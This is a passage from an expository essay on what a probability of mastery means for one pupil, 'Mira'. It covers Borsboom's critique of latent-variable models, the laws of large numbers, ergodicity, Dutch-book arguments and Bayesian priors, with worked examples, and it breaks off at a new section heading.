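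If 100 pupils of Mira's ability answer an item on which the model gives 0.8, both readings predict about 80 right answers. To tell the readings apart, we would have to give the same pupils the same item again, with no memory of the first attempt. If each pupil has a 0.8 chance of answering correctly each time, about 64 will be right both times, 32 right once and 4 wrong both times. If 80 of them know the answer and 20 do not, 80 will be right both times and 20 wrong both times. A second, equally difficult item would not help, because a pupil may know one and not the other. The model treats answers to different items as independent at a given ability, so both readings then predict 64, 32 and 4.

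A model that fits the data perfectly may not describe any one pupil. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration in which people tossed coins, with heads counted as right answers and tails as wrong ones. The results fit the Rasch model perfectly, though no ability produced them.

Under the sampling reading, a frequentist has a proper series, since one can in principle keep finding new pupils. But these pupils all have the same ability, which the teacher doesn't know. If the pool and the model are fixed, they also have the same expected proportion of right answers, so either all or none of them are masters, and the frequency of mastery is again 0 or 1. To get a frequency of 65 or 95 percent, one has to group pupils by something the teacher can see, such as their scores.

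### From differences between people to one person

Borsboom and colleagues go further and argue that models of how people differ do not justify conclusions about what goes on inside any one of them. They object to sentences like "Mira's ability caused her right answers", because a cause has to vary along with its effect. In a model of many people who each take a test once, ability varies from person to person, so differences in ability can explain differences in answers. But the model gives each person one fixed ability, which can't vary along with that person's answers.

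The claim that Mira would have got fewer items right if she had been less able is like one that Borsboom and colleagues discuss, that Einstein would have scored lower on an intelligence test if he had been less intelligent. They think this is really a comparison between people. We know that less intelligent people score lower, but the model contains no information about whether Einstein, with his own way of thinking, would have performed like them if something had reduced his intelligence.

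The missing assumption, which psychometricians call local homogeneity, is that the model that holds across people also holds within each person. Earlier work had shown that this does not follow from the model's other assumptions, and Borsboom and colleagues add that nobody can test it, because the test would need Mr Brown's treatment. A good fit across people does not make it likely either. Peter Molenaar and others simulated people who each had a different internal structure, with one underlying factor for some, two for others, and so on. A simple model with one or two factors fitted the group's data excellently, even when most of the people had some other structure.

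People at the same ability level may not solve problems in the same way, either. Borsboom and colleagues imagine two equally intelligent people who fail the same item, one because he has trouble remembering patterns and the other because he has trouble mentally rotating shapes. Likewise, pupils with the same score on fractions may be missing different steps.

Van der Linden's list of slips, guesses and lapses of attention is some evidence that the chance is partly in the person, since people sometimes get an item wrong that they got right the day before. This supports the idea that Mira's answers vary, but it doesn't show that they vary with a steady probability, or that the probability is the one the model gives for people of her ability.

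In his dissertation, Borsboom defends the stochastic subject against Holland's quip. He argues that individual propensities are theoretically useful because they let classical test theory and item response theory fit together in one account. A psychologist whose theory is about individual tendencies may use it to derive predictions about groups, even if a theory without such tendencies would predict the same, since every theory has rivals that fit the data equally well. He doesn't think general arguments can decide between the two readings. The choice depends on psychological theory about whether a given trait applies to individuals or only to comparisons between them. This seems right, but it means that a teacher can't find out from the statistics alone whether the 0.8 is Mira's own propensity.

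Another reply, which Borsboom and colleagues raise themselves, is that some measurements of differences between people also apply to changes in one person. If Einstein had been taller, he could have reached a higher shelf, as taller people can, and we could have checked this by giving him platform shoes. Borsboom and colleagues doubt that intelligence is like this but allow that moods and states of arousal may be, because a person could differ from herself over time in the same way that she differs from other people now.

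A school skill might resemble height more than intelligence does, because teachers deliberately try to change it and can observe the results. If teaching moved pupils from an ability of 1 to an ability of 4, and they then answered every kind of item like pupils who were already at 4, that would be decent evidence that the scale means the same within a pupil as between pupils. But it would not be enough to draw conclusions about Mira if some pupils got there by learning to borrow first and others by learning to simplify first, because an average over pupils can hide both routes. Borsboom and colleagues recommend taking many measurements of the same person over time.

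A teacher may also care only whether Mira will get the next item right, not why. For that, a frequency among similar pupils might be enough. The argument of Borsboom and colleagues is mostly about explanation, so it doesn't rule out this modest use. But the teacher still has to decide which pupils are similar, and if she turns to Mira's own record for help, she meets the difficulty that Lord and Novick assumed away. Mira was being taught while that record built up, so she may have changed.

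## The law of large numbers when learners and conditions differ

A teacher might hope to learn Mira's probability from a long enough record despite these difficulties. This hope rests on the law of large numbers, a family of theorems about the average of many uncertain results. The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli proved the first of them, which was published in 1713, eight years after his death.

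Bernoulli imagined someone drawing objects from a collection in which a share p are of some kind, and putting each object back before drawing the next. Let X be the number of objects of that kind in n draws. Choose any margin ε, however small, and any number c, however large. Bernoulli proved that once n is big enough,

P(|X/n − p| > ε) < 1/(c + 1).

The observed share, X/n, can still miss p by more than ε, but with enough draws this becomes as improbable as one likes.

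Bernoulli also calculated how many draws are enough. In *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers*, Seneta (2013) discusses Bernoulli's example, in which p is 0.6, the margin is two percentage points, and c is 1,000. Bernoulli's formula requires about 25,500 draws. A formula that Pafnuty Chebyshev published in 1846 requires 12,242. The normal curve, which Abraham De Moivre had discovered by 1733 while working on the same problem, gives about 6,500.

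Bernoulli's theorem assumes that p is known, but Bernoulli wanted to estimate an unknown p from the results, as a teacher does. Pierre-Simon Laplace did this in two ways. In 1774 he treated every value of p as equally likely beforehand and used Bayes' theorem to show that, after many trials, p very probably lies close to the observed share. In 1814 he calculated an interval around the observed share, much like a modern confidence interval. The two approaches approximately agree when records are long, as the historian Isaac Todhunter noted in 1865.

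### Trials with different probabilities

Bernoulli assumed the same p at every draw. People sometimes conclude that the law fails for a class of pupils who differ, or for a worksheet of items that differ. This is a mistake. In 1837 the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson, who gave the law its name, let each trial have a probability of its own, p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. He showed that for large n the observed share is very probably close to the average of these probabilities,

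p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n.

Chebyshev complained that Poisson's proof gave no bound on the error, and supplied one. The proof that students now learn came later, from Irenée-Jules Bienaymé in 1853 and Chebyshev in 1867. It uses the variance, which is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. An answer that is right with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. The variances of independent answers add up, so the number of right answers has a variance of at most n/4, and the share of right answers has a variance of at most 1/(4n). Bienaymé and Chebyshev proved that a quantity lies ε or more from its mean with a probability no greater than its variance divided by ε². Therefore

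P(|X/n − p̄| ≥ ε) ≤ 1/(4nε²),

whatever the individual probabilities are. If 1,000 pupils answer one item each, the share of right answers misses p̄ by five points or more with a probability of at most 10 percent.

Kolmogorov's 1930 theorem covers the whole infinite sequence of answers, whereas Bernoulli, Poisson and Chebyshev considered one large n at a time. For independent answers marked right or wrong, the theorem implies that, with probability 1, the gap between the observed share of right answers and p̄ shrinks to zero as n grows. Mathematicians call this the strong law and the earlier form the weak law.

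Differences between pupils make the share of right answers slightly steadier. Suppose half the pupils in a group get an item right with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5. The average variance of an answer is 0.17, compared with 0.21 if every pupil had a probability of 0.7. With 1,000 pupils, the share typically differs from 0.7 by 1.3 percentage points in the mixed group and 1.4 in the uniform group.

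### An average that may describe nobody

In the mixed group, the share of right answers settles near 0.7, but no pupil has a 0.7 probability of answering correctly. If these probabilities hold across the pool, half the pupils have mastered the skill by the 80 percent standard and the other half are well short of it. A teacher who treated 0.7 as each pupil's probability would conclude that nobody had mastered the skill.

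Setting each pupil ten items would show that the group is mixed. If everyone were at 0.7, about 27 percent of pupils would score exactly seven. In the mixed group only about 9 percent would, because most pupils at 0.9 would score higher and most at 0.5 would score lower. If the teacher picked pupils at random and set each only one item, she could not tell the mixed group from one where everyone was at 0.7, however many pupils she tested.

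The article *Ecological fallacy* gives the example of a survey in which about 1 percent of teenagers reported a panic attack in the past two weeks. This does not mean that every teenager has a 1 percent chance of a panic attack in any two weeks, because a few may have them often and most may never have one.

The same thing can happen with one pupil. Suppose Mira gets plain sums right with probability 0.95 and word problems with probability 0.55. On a long worksheet with equal numbers of each, her share of right answers settles near 0.75. If three-quarters of the items are plain sums, it settles near 0.85. Neither number is her probability of getting any single item right. Under the pool definition she has mastered the second pool but not the first, although her skills are the same in both cases, so the choice of how many word problems to include helps determine whether she counts as a master.

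The average need not settle. Suppose Mira gets one plain sum, then two word problems, four plain sums, eight word problems, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The average of her probabilities eventually keeps swinging between about 0.68 and 0.82, and her share of right answers swings with it. The law still holds, because her share of right answers stays close to the average. But von Mises would say there is no probability here, since the frequency has no limit. Seneta notes more generally that Poisson's theorem is mainly about proportions losing their variability, whereas Bernoulli's is about proportions becoming stable.

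### Answers that depend on each other

Dependence between answers can break the law. Suppose each of n answers has variance σ², and any two answers have a correlation of ρ. The correlation is 0 if one answer gives no information about the other and 1 if the two are always both right or both wrong. The variance of a sum consists of the variances of its terms plus a covariance, here ρσ², for every ordered pair of terms. There are n terms and n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so

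Var(X) = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ².

To get the variance of the share of right answers, divide by n²:

Var(X/n) = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0, this is σ²/n, which shrinks to zero as the answers accumulate. If ρ is positive, it shrinks only as far as ρσ². Since m independent answers would give a variance of σ²/m, n correlated answers are worth

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, ten answers are worth about 5, a hundred are worth about 9, and a thousand are worth 9.9. No number of answers, however large, is worth more than 10.

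A correlation of this size can arise easily. In 1839 Bienaymé described a scheme he called the persistence of causes, in which chance picks one of several causes, each with its own probability of success, and that cause lasts for a whole set of trials. For Mira, the cause might be a night's sleep. Suppose half her days are good and half are bad, and she gets 93 percent of items right on good days and 67 percent on bad days. Her average is 80 percent, and two answers from the same day have a correlation of about 0.1. If her teacher gives her more and more items on one day, her share of right answers will settle near 93 or 67 percent, not 80. The law holds for her probability on that day, but the teacher wanted to know her average across days.

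The remedy is to spread the test over several days. A hundred answers from one day estimate the share about as precisely as nine independent answers, but ten answers on each of ten days estimate it about as precisely as 53, provided that one day does not affect the next. If answers far apart in time are nearly independent, the variance of the share still shrinks to zero, but more slowly than it would if all the answers were independent.

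Pupils' results can also depend on one another. If 30 classmates' results have a correlation of 0.1 because the pupils share a teacher, those results provide about as much information as the results of eight unrelated pupils.

### Learning and short records

A pupil's probability of a right answer changes as she learns, so her record has no fixed probability to approach. Suppose that Mira's probability climbs steadily from 0.3 to 0.9 over 100 items. By Poisson's theorem, her share of right answers will probably be close to the average of these probabilities, 0.6. But that was her probability halfway through, and by the end she is at 0.9, well above the standard for mastery.

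The teacher could ignore Mira's older answers. Over the last ten items, her probability of a right answer averages 0.87, which is close to her present level, but the share of right answers in ten items typically differs from that average by about 11 percentage points. Over the last 50 items, the typical difference falls to 6 points, but her average probability is only 0.75. A longer record reduces the error due to chance but increases the error due to changes in her probability, and no length removes both.

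Even if Mira didn't change and her answers were independent, ten answers would be too few for the law to be of much use. For ten answers and a margin of ten points, the Bienaymé–Chebyshev bound is 1/(4 × 10 × 0.01), or 2.5, which gives no information because no probability exceeds 1. If her true proportion is 0.8, the exact probability that her score on ten random items misses it by more than ten points is about 23 percent. Reducing that to 5 percent takes about 60 items.

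### Averages over people and averages over time

In the mixed group, an average over people differs from any one person's average over time. Psychologists call a process ergodic if the two kinds of average are equal. In a table of an ergodic process with 100 rows for people and 100 columns for days, the average of any column equals the average of any row, apart from chance variation, and the same is true of the spread and other statistics. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* gives an example of how demanding this condition is. If smoking were ergodic and 20 percent of a population smoked, everyone would be a smoker for 20 percent of their life.

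The psychologist Peter Molenaar brought the term ergodicity into psychology and used it to argue for more research on single people over time in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004). ("Idiographic" means concerned with the individual case.) Ergodicity requires that everyone follow the same process (homogeneity) and that the statistical properties of the process stay constant over time (stationarity). Molenaar held that psychology rarely meets either condition, and so reached much the same conclusion as Borsboom and colleagues about studies of differences between people. Molenaar and Campbell's *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* concludes that analyses of differences between people do not apply to individuals "except on rare occasions".

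School learning violates both conditions. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, give the example of pupils learning to differentiate in a mathematics class. Their frustration probably falls as their skill grows, so the process is not stationary. In another example, adapted from a 1993 study, most children who put more effort into a task do better and then feel more in control. This feeling leads some of them to try harder the next time and others to relax. An average over these children could suggest that feeling in control has little effect on effort, although it affects every one of them.

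Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, measured the difference in six existing datasets. In one, 78 people, 43 of them with anxiety or depression, rated their moods by phone four times a day for 30 days. In another, researchers recorded the heart activity of 69 people during a sleep study. The other four were mood diaries, kept by 83 people with personality disorders, by 63 and 64 people in two treatment trials, and by 535 Dutch volunteers. Fisher and colleagues used each observation in two ways, as part of one person's record over time and as part of a snapshot of many people on one occasion. (For the Dutch volunteers, they took the snapshots from 58 people with especially long diaries.)

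The average of the individual records matched the average of the snapshots for 14 of 15 measures. This was almost bound to happen, because in a complete table the average of the row averages equals the average of the column averages, however different the rows are. In the mixed group of pupils, too, the row averages of 0.9 and 0.5 average to 0.7, which is also the average of each column.

In the snapshots from the first dataset, worry and depressed mood had an average correlation of 0.71, so people who worried more than others were usually also more depressed. Within individuals over time, the average correlation was 0.40, ranging from −0.11 for one person to 0.89 for another. In nine comparisons of this kind, the individuals' correlations were 2.1 to 4 times as spread out as those of the snapshots. Fisher and colleagues concluded that, even in the best case, a range that should have included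 99.7 percent of individuals based on the snapshots included only 68 percent.

Ellen Hamaker and Oisín Ryan objected in a letter to the journal that the spread of the snapshots measures how much a statistic calculated from a few dozen people changes from one snapshot to the next, not how much people differ. This matters most for another of the study's results, that the measures themselves varied nearly eight times as much within individuals as between them. For depressed mood, the figure between individuals is 2.8 points on a 100-point scale. People in a sample that combines patients with healthy volunteers differ by much more than that, so 2.8 must be the variation in the average of 78 people. Such an average varies less than one person's ratings, so the ratio does not mean that people vary more over time than they differ from each other. In *Reply to Hamaker and Ryan*, Fisher, Jeronimus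 and Medaglia responded that snapshots of the same sample are unstable over time.

This objection weakens the result about correlations less. If everyone followed the same process, correlations computed from 80 occasions for each person would vary about as much as correlations computed from snapshots of 80 people. Successive ratings by the same person resemble each other, which adds to the spread, but after Fisher and colleagues removed this resemblance, the individuals' correlations were still about 2.6 times as spread out on average as the snapshot correlations. So people do seem to differ in how their moods and heart rates behave, but none of the six datasets contains answers to test items.

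Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, come closer to the case of a pupil. They gave 101 adults aged 20 to 31 nine tasks testing memory and mental speed, in about 100 daily sessions over six months. People who do better than others on one such task generally do better on the rest, and psychologists attribute this to a common factor, general intelligence. When the researchers looked at how each person's performance varied from day to day, the common factor was much less prominent, and the pattern of correlations differed from person to person. They hadn't expected ergodicity, because the participants were practising the tasks, but wanted to find out how far the data would depart from it. So if Mira does unusually well on borrowing one day, her teacher shouldn't assume from differences between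 pupils that she will also do unusually well on simplifying that day.

Ergodicity is a stricter condition than a teacher needs. Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, point out that researchers can often generalise from groups to individuals once they account for how people differ or change. If researchers split the mixed group into the pupils at 0.9 and the pupils at 0.5, each subgroup's average would describe every pupil in it. Adolf and Fried add that how many of these differences and changes researchers must account for, and whether the result still means anything, depends on the phenomenon, the population and the length of time. A teacher who only wants the probability of a right answer needs pupils who share that probability and keep it for the length of the test, but they can differ in mood and in how they learn.

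### Why the law cannot define probability

It would be circular to define a probability as the number that frequencies settle near and cite the law of large numbers as proof that such a number exists, because the law's conclusions already use the word "probability". Bernoulli's conclusion is that a large gap between the observed share and p has a small probability, and Kolmogorov's is that the gap shrinks to zero with probability 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar charge against the older classical definition, in which a probability is the share of "equally possible" cases in which something happens. It is hard to explain "equally possible" except as "equally probable".

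A frequentist might reply that the probability in the law's conclusion is also a frequency. If many people each tossed a fair coin 10,000 times, nearly all would get heads close to half the time. But the law implies only that this would very probably happen, so the frequentist would have to explain that probability too, by imagining many such crowds, and so on without end.

An event with probability 1 is not certain to happen. If a fair coin is tossed endlessly, every particular sequence of heads and tails, including all heads, has probability 0, but one of them has to occur.

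Von Mises avoided this circle by assuming that frequencies have limits instead of trying to prove it. Dawid thinks the behaviour of real frequencies gives this assumption some support, although nobody could ever have enough data to determine a limit exactly. The theorem cannot explain why real frequencies are so stable, since it only applies to trials that are already independent and have definite probabilities. De Moivre attributed the stability to "ORIGINAL DESIGN", meaning God's design.

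Dawid also considers statisticians who interpret a model of coin tosses as only the claim that the share of heads will approach p. In 2004 he extended this idea to other models, interpreting each as the claim that every event to which it gives probability 1 will happen. He admits that this may discard too much. For example, a weather model may include the correlation between the noon temperatures in Greenwich and New York on one particular day, and there may be no natural series of similar days in which to observe it. The problem is worse for Mira. If the model gives a 95 percent probability that she has mastered fractions, then neither mastery nor its absence has probability 1, so under this interpretation the 95 percent alone implies nothing about her.

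The law is true on every interpretation of probability because it follows from axioms that all sides accept. If Mira's answers are independent and each is right with probability 0.8, her share of right answers in 10,000 will be between 0.78 and 0.82 with a probability of more than 99.99 percent. A frequentist can read this as a statement about how often such runs of answers would come close to 0.8. To someone who thinks of probability as degree of belief, it means that anyone who is 80 percent confident that each answer will be right, and whose confidence doesn't change as the others come in, must be almost certain that the share will be close to 0.8.

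## Probability as degree of belief, updated on one learner's answers

The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed the degree-of-belief view in the late 1920s. Savage (1972) built a theory of statistics on it in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, and warned that the subject had scarcely any accepted facts. On this view, Mira's case doesn't have to belong to a series of similar cases, because the probability measures only her teacher's confidence.

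De Finetti measured a person's confidence by the price they would put on a bet. For example, a ticket might pay $1 if Mira has mastered fractions and nothing if she hasn't. If the teacher would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at 70 cents, the teacher's probability that Mira has mastered fractions is 0.7.

Money complicates this because a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, and some people enjoy gambling for its own sake. A bet can also influence its own outcome, since a teacher with money on Mira's mastery might give her extra lessons.

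Ramsey therefore worked from preferences. Suppose the teacher can give Mira another week of fractions or move her on. She values moving on at 10 if Mira is a master and at 0 if she isn't, and she values the extra week at 7. If she finds the two options equally good, her probability of mastery must be 0.7. In general, someone who is indifferent between A and a gamble that gives B if X is true and C otherwise has

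P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)),

where u is the value the person puts on each outcome. Ramsey fixed the values with an event the person doesn't care about, such as a coin toss. If swapping the prizes for heads and tails makes no difference to her, she gives heads a probability of one half, and whatever she likes exactly as much as an even chance of B or C has a value halfway between them.

Savage similarly derived probabilities from preferences that obey certain consistency axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a weakness of such derivations is that the same preferences can also be represented without probabilities.

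*On rereading Savage* (2021) argues that because people bet on single events, such as Donald Trump's re-election in 2024, these events must have probabilities that are not long-run frequencies. But the betting shows only that people have prices for single events. Von Mises could have accepted that and denied that the prices were probabilities. To answer him, a subjectivist has to explain why the prices should obey the rules of probability.

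### A sure loss on Mira

Suppose the teacher is 70 percent confident that Mira has mastered fractions and 40 percent confident that she hasn't. A bookmaker sells the teacher a $1 ticket on mastery for 70 cents and a $1 ticket on non-mastery for 40 cents. The teacher has paid $1.10, and exactly one ticket will pay out, so she loses 10 cents whether or not Mira has mastered fractions. If the teacher's figures were 50 and 40 percent, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for 90 cents and collect $1.

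Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Any set of prices that breaks the axioms of probability allows a Dutch book, and John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved separately in 1955 that prices obeying the axioms never do. De Finetti called prices coherent if they don't allow a Dutch book.

Deriving a rule about belief from this theorem requires further premises. A person who is confident to degree q must regard q as a fair price for buying or selling the ticket. Prices that are fair for each ticket separately must also be fair for all the tickets together, an assumption known as the package principle. And the guaranteed loss must mean that the beliefs themselves are faulty.

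One objection is that the teacher can decline to bet, or may never meet a bookmaker. The usual reply, which many philosophers trace to Ramsey, is that the loss only illustrates an inconsistency in how she values the two tickets. Together they are worth exactly a dollar, but she values them at $1.10 because someone has described the dollar to her in two parts.

Hájek objected that if bookmakers made mistakes, a person with incoherent prices might be certain to win, so the same reasoning seems to recommend incoherence. He answered that if people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones, a coherent person takes the sure gains too, and only an incoherent person is exposed to sure losses.

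The package principle is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a man with four dollars who needs two for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets but not both, since losing both would leave him without the fare. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who has already bet a lot that he will make no more bets that day, and so would refuse any further bet at any price. Paying the bets in units of value instead of dollars helps only if the values of separate payoffs can be added together, which is a further assumption about what the person wants.

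De Finetti came to distrust the betting argument, because someone who faces an opponent has a reason to hide her real prices. According to Berkovitz's *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, he later preferred a scheme in which people state their probabilities and are penalized for error. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the squared gaps between each probability and its outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If the teacher states 0.7 for mastery and 0.4 for non-mastery, her penalty is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 if Mira is a master and 0.7² + 0.6² = 0.85 if she isn't. If the teacher had stated 0.65 and 0.35, her penalty would have been 0.245 or 0.845. The coherent figures give a smaller penalty in both cases, and the scheme needs no opponent.

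These arguments give the teacher a good reason to make her probabilities add up to 1, but no reason to choose 0.65 and 0.35 over 0.05 and 0.95.

Another limit, which Berkovitz stresses, is that de Finetti gave probabilities only to events that somebody can verify, since a bet on anything else can never be settled. Mastery of a pool of items roughly qualifies, because the teacher could set Mira every item. Whether a latent "known" state qualifies is more doubtful. De Finetti did not define verification precisely and allowed some highly theoretical cases, but on a strict reading, a program's 95 percent probability that Mira "knows the skill" would be only an intermediate step in predicting her answers.

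### Changing one's mind about a fixed fact

Coherence constrains a person's opinions at one moment. Subjectivists add a rule for changing opinions, called conditioning. Under this rule, someone who learns E, and nothing more, should now be as confident of H as she previously was of H given E.

The American philosopher David Lewis constructed a Dutch book for this rule too. Suppose the teacher gives Mira an even chance of passing a test. She is 80 percent confident of mastery given a pass, but plans to be only 60 percent confident if Mira does pass. Before the test, the bookmaker sells her three tickets:

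- for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if Mira passes and is a master;
- for 40 cents, a ticket that pays 80 cents if Mira fails;
- for 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if Mira passes.

By the teacher's own figures, all three tickets are fairly priced. If Mira fails, the teacher has paid 90 cents and gets back 80. If Mira passes, the teacher collects 20 cents. The bookmaker then offers the teacher 60 cents, which she now thinks fair, for a promise to pay him $1 if Mira is a master. The first ticket would cover that $1, so the teacher again ends up with 80 cents for the 90 she paid.

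The trick works only against someone who has settled on the plan in advance, so a teacher who changes her mind unexpectedly is safe. Gallow, another philosopher, found that conditioning can also be exploitable if the things one might learn overlap. Suppose a teacher thinks Mira has an independent 80 percent chance of getting each of two items right. On learning that Mira got at least one right, the teacher gives a probability of two-thirds that she got both. An assistant then names one item that Mira got right. Conditioning on "item 1 was right" raises the two-thirds to 80 percent, and so does conditioning on "item 2 was right". The teacher can foresee this rise before the assistant speaks, and a bookmaker can exploit it. If the assistant names item 1, she should condition on the fact that he chose to report it, which leaves her at two-thirds if he picks at random when both are right. Likewise,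 a teacher judging a portfolio of only a pupil's best work should take into account how the work was chosen.

Conditioning doesn't use repetition, because the uncertainty is about a fact that is already fixed. Wagenmakers's *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* reprints part of a 1974 preface in which de Finetti made the title's claim, meaning that probability exists only in people's opinions. In his view it makes no difference whether someone is unsure about the future, a forgotten past, or something she could work out but hasn't, such as the 2,001st digit of π. A frequentist is right that repeated checks of Mira's mastery would always give the same result, but her teacher still doesn't know which one.

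Harold Jeffreys, himself a Bayesian, would not assign a probability of 0.1 to the 10,000th digit of *e* being a 5, because mathematics determines the digit. The probability axioms support his position, since they assign every necessary truth a probability of 1. This is a difficulty for subjectivists, but not in Mira's case, where the teacher could not find the answer by any calculation.

### Mira's ten answers

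To apply conditioning to Mira, her teacher needs a prior for p, Mira's true proportion. A convenient choice is a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) is a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose height is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1),

and its mean is a/(a + b). The curve is high where the teacher thinks p is likely to be. For any given p, a run of eight right answers and two wrong ones has probability p⁸(1 − p)². Bayes' theorem multiplies the two expressions, and the result is proportional to p^(a + 7) × (1 − p)^(b + 1), which is Beta(a + 8, b + 2). Each right answer adds 1 to a, and each wrong answer adds 1 to b.

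A teacher who thinks all values of p equally likely has the flat prior, Beta(1,1). After Mira's test she has Beta(9,3), with a mean of 0.75, which is also her probability that Mira will get the next item right. Her probability of mastery is the area under the curve from 0.8 to 1:

1 − (55 × 0.8⁹ − 99 × 0.8¹⁰ + 45 × 0.8¹¹) ≈ 0.38.

The probability was 0.20 before the test, so a score of eight out of ten has nearly doubled it. She can also say that there is a 95 percent probability that p lies between 0.48 and 0.94, a claim about Mira that the confidence interval for the same score does not justify.

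A second teacher, who has seen Mira do good work, starts from Beta(8,2), with a mean of 0.8. A third, who has seen her struggle, starts from Beta(2,8), with a mean of 0.2. The table gives each teacher's probability that Mira has mastered the skill, before any test and after each of three possible results.

| Prior | No test | 8 of 10 | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 20% | 38% | 46% | 99.5% |
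| Beta(8,2) | 56% | 54% | 52% | 99.6% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.002% | 0.2% | 9% | 85% |

After ten answers, the teachers' estimates differ widely. The third teacher's prior counts for as much as ten answers, so her new mean of 0.5 is halfway between her old 0.2 and Mira's 0.8. After a hundred answers, her prior has one-eleventh of the weight. If Mira gets 90 of the hundred right, the three means are 0.89, 0.89 and 0.84, and all three teachers think Mira has probably mastered the skill.

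In the column for 80 of 100, the means have also drawn together, at 0.79, 0.80 and 0.75, but the probabilities of mastery still differ, because small differences of opinion about p matter most when p is close to the standard. Even with 800 right out of 1,000, the first teacher would put the probability of mastery near 49 percent, and the third teacher would put it at about one in three. The prior matters longest for pupils near the standard, and those are the pupils teachers mostly need a test for.

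### What the assessor contributes

Critics of the subjective theory say that it makes mastery depend on who is judging it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the theory permissive because it allows opinions most of us would call crazy, as long as they are coherent. The statistician R. A. Fisher thought such probabilities measured only psychological tendencies and were useless to science.

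Berkovitz thinks this misreads de Finetti, who expected people to reason carefully from all the information they had when assigning probabilities. By that standard, the third teacher must be able to explain why she put Mira's chance of mastery at 1 in 50,000. But careful people with the same information may still disagree, and de Finetti offers no rule for deciding between them.

Other subjectivists expect people's beliefs to move closer together as data accumulate, as her teachers' beliefs do after Mira gets 90 of 100 answers right. This works only if nobody rules out the truth at the start. A teacher who gives zero probability to values of p above 0.7 will never think Mira has achieved mastery, even after 1,000 right answers. The teachers must also agree about how answers depend on p, and Mira's p must stay the same while they collect her answers, though programs that track learners drop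 this last assumption. Even when these conditions hold, the teachers' conclusions after a short test still depend on their starting beliefs. And if the teachers share a mistaken assumption, such as that Mira's answers on one day are independent, they will agree on a wrong conclusion.

Objective Bayesians want to fix the prior by rule. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing, among the distributions compatible with what one knows, the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

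−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

If the teacher knows only that Mira either is or isn't a master, entropy is greatest when each has probability 0.5. But if she spreads her belief evenly over p, the probability of mastery is 0.2, and if she spreads it evenly over p², the chance of two right answers in a row, it is 0.36. Philosophers call this Bertrand's paradox and often illustrate it with a factory that makes cubes up to a foot wide. The chance that a cube is less than half a foot wide seems to be 1/2 if we spread our belief evenly over its width, and 1/4 if we spread it evenly over the area of its faces.

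Jaynes answered that equivalent versions of a problem should get the same probabilities, and looked for priors that don't change when the problem is restated. For an unknown success rate, he arrived at a prior proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is concentrated near 0 and 1. With this prior, Mira's ten answers give Beta(8,2) and a 56 percent probability of mastery, against 38 percent with the flat prior. So two respectable ways of expressing ignorance disagree about whether she is more likely than not to have mastered the material. Objective Bayesians have to concede that, before applying their rule, one must decide exactly what one is ignorant of. Some critics would rather have the teacher report a range than one number.

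Flat priors on individual items can even imply an extreme prior on mastery. Béguin and Straat (2019), in *On the Number of Items in Testing Mastery of Learning Objectives*, define a master as someone with more than an 80 percent chance of answering each item correctly, and give each item its own flat prior. On a ten-item test, mastery then has a prior probability of 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million, and eight right answers raise it only to about one in two million. Béguin and Straat avoid the problem by reporting a Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds of mastery. For eight out of ten it is 4.6, which would raise a teacher's probability of mastery from 50 to 82 percent. They require a factor of 20 before they accept mastery, because a pupil who passes wrongly may miss teaching that she needs.

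The Bayes factor also depends on how non-masters are defined. The factor of 4.6 compares masters with everyone else. If the comparison is with pupils who have less than a 60 percent chance of answering each item correctly, the same eight out of ten gives a factor of 142. Béguin and Straat also used real answers to 175 mathematics items to estimate how often masters and non-masters got each one right, and the averages were 84 and 33 percent. On ten-item tests built from those items, 99 percent of the answer patterns with eight right counted as mastery. Most of the gain comes from knowing how other pupils answered.

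The prior can also come from earlier learners. Levy (2016), in *Advances in Bayesian Modeling in Educational Research*, imagines a skill that 15 percent of pupils have mastered and an item that masters get right 90 percent of the time and non-masters 20 percent. After one right answer, the probability of mastery is

(0.9 × 0.15) / (0.9 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85) ≈ 0.44.

Masters get the second item right 95 percent of the time and non-masters 25 percent, so a right answer on it raises the learner's probability of mastery to 0.75. In a school where 40 percent of pupils were masters, the first answer alone would have raised it to 0.75.

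This is the most practical of the replies, because the prior now comes from a count. It also moves much closer to the frequency view, since the 15 percent describes a group. The teacher still has to use her own judgement to decide whether Mira belongs with those pupils.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends a version of the position between the two main views, on which the evidence fixes a probability whatever the assessor thinks. He defines the evidential probability of a hypothesis h as P(h | e), where e is everything the assessor knows and P measures how plausible hypotheses are before any investigation. He declines to say how to measure P, and argues that a vague but powerful notion can be worth using before anyone defines it. That may be fair in philosophy, but it gives Mira's teachers no way to find out which of them is right. Some philosophers, including James Joyce, doubt that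 such probabilities exist.

### Evidence about one student

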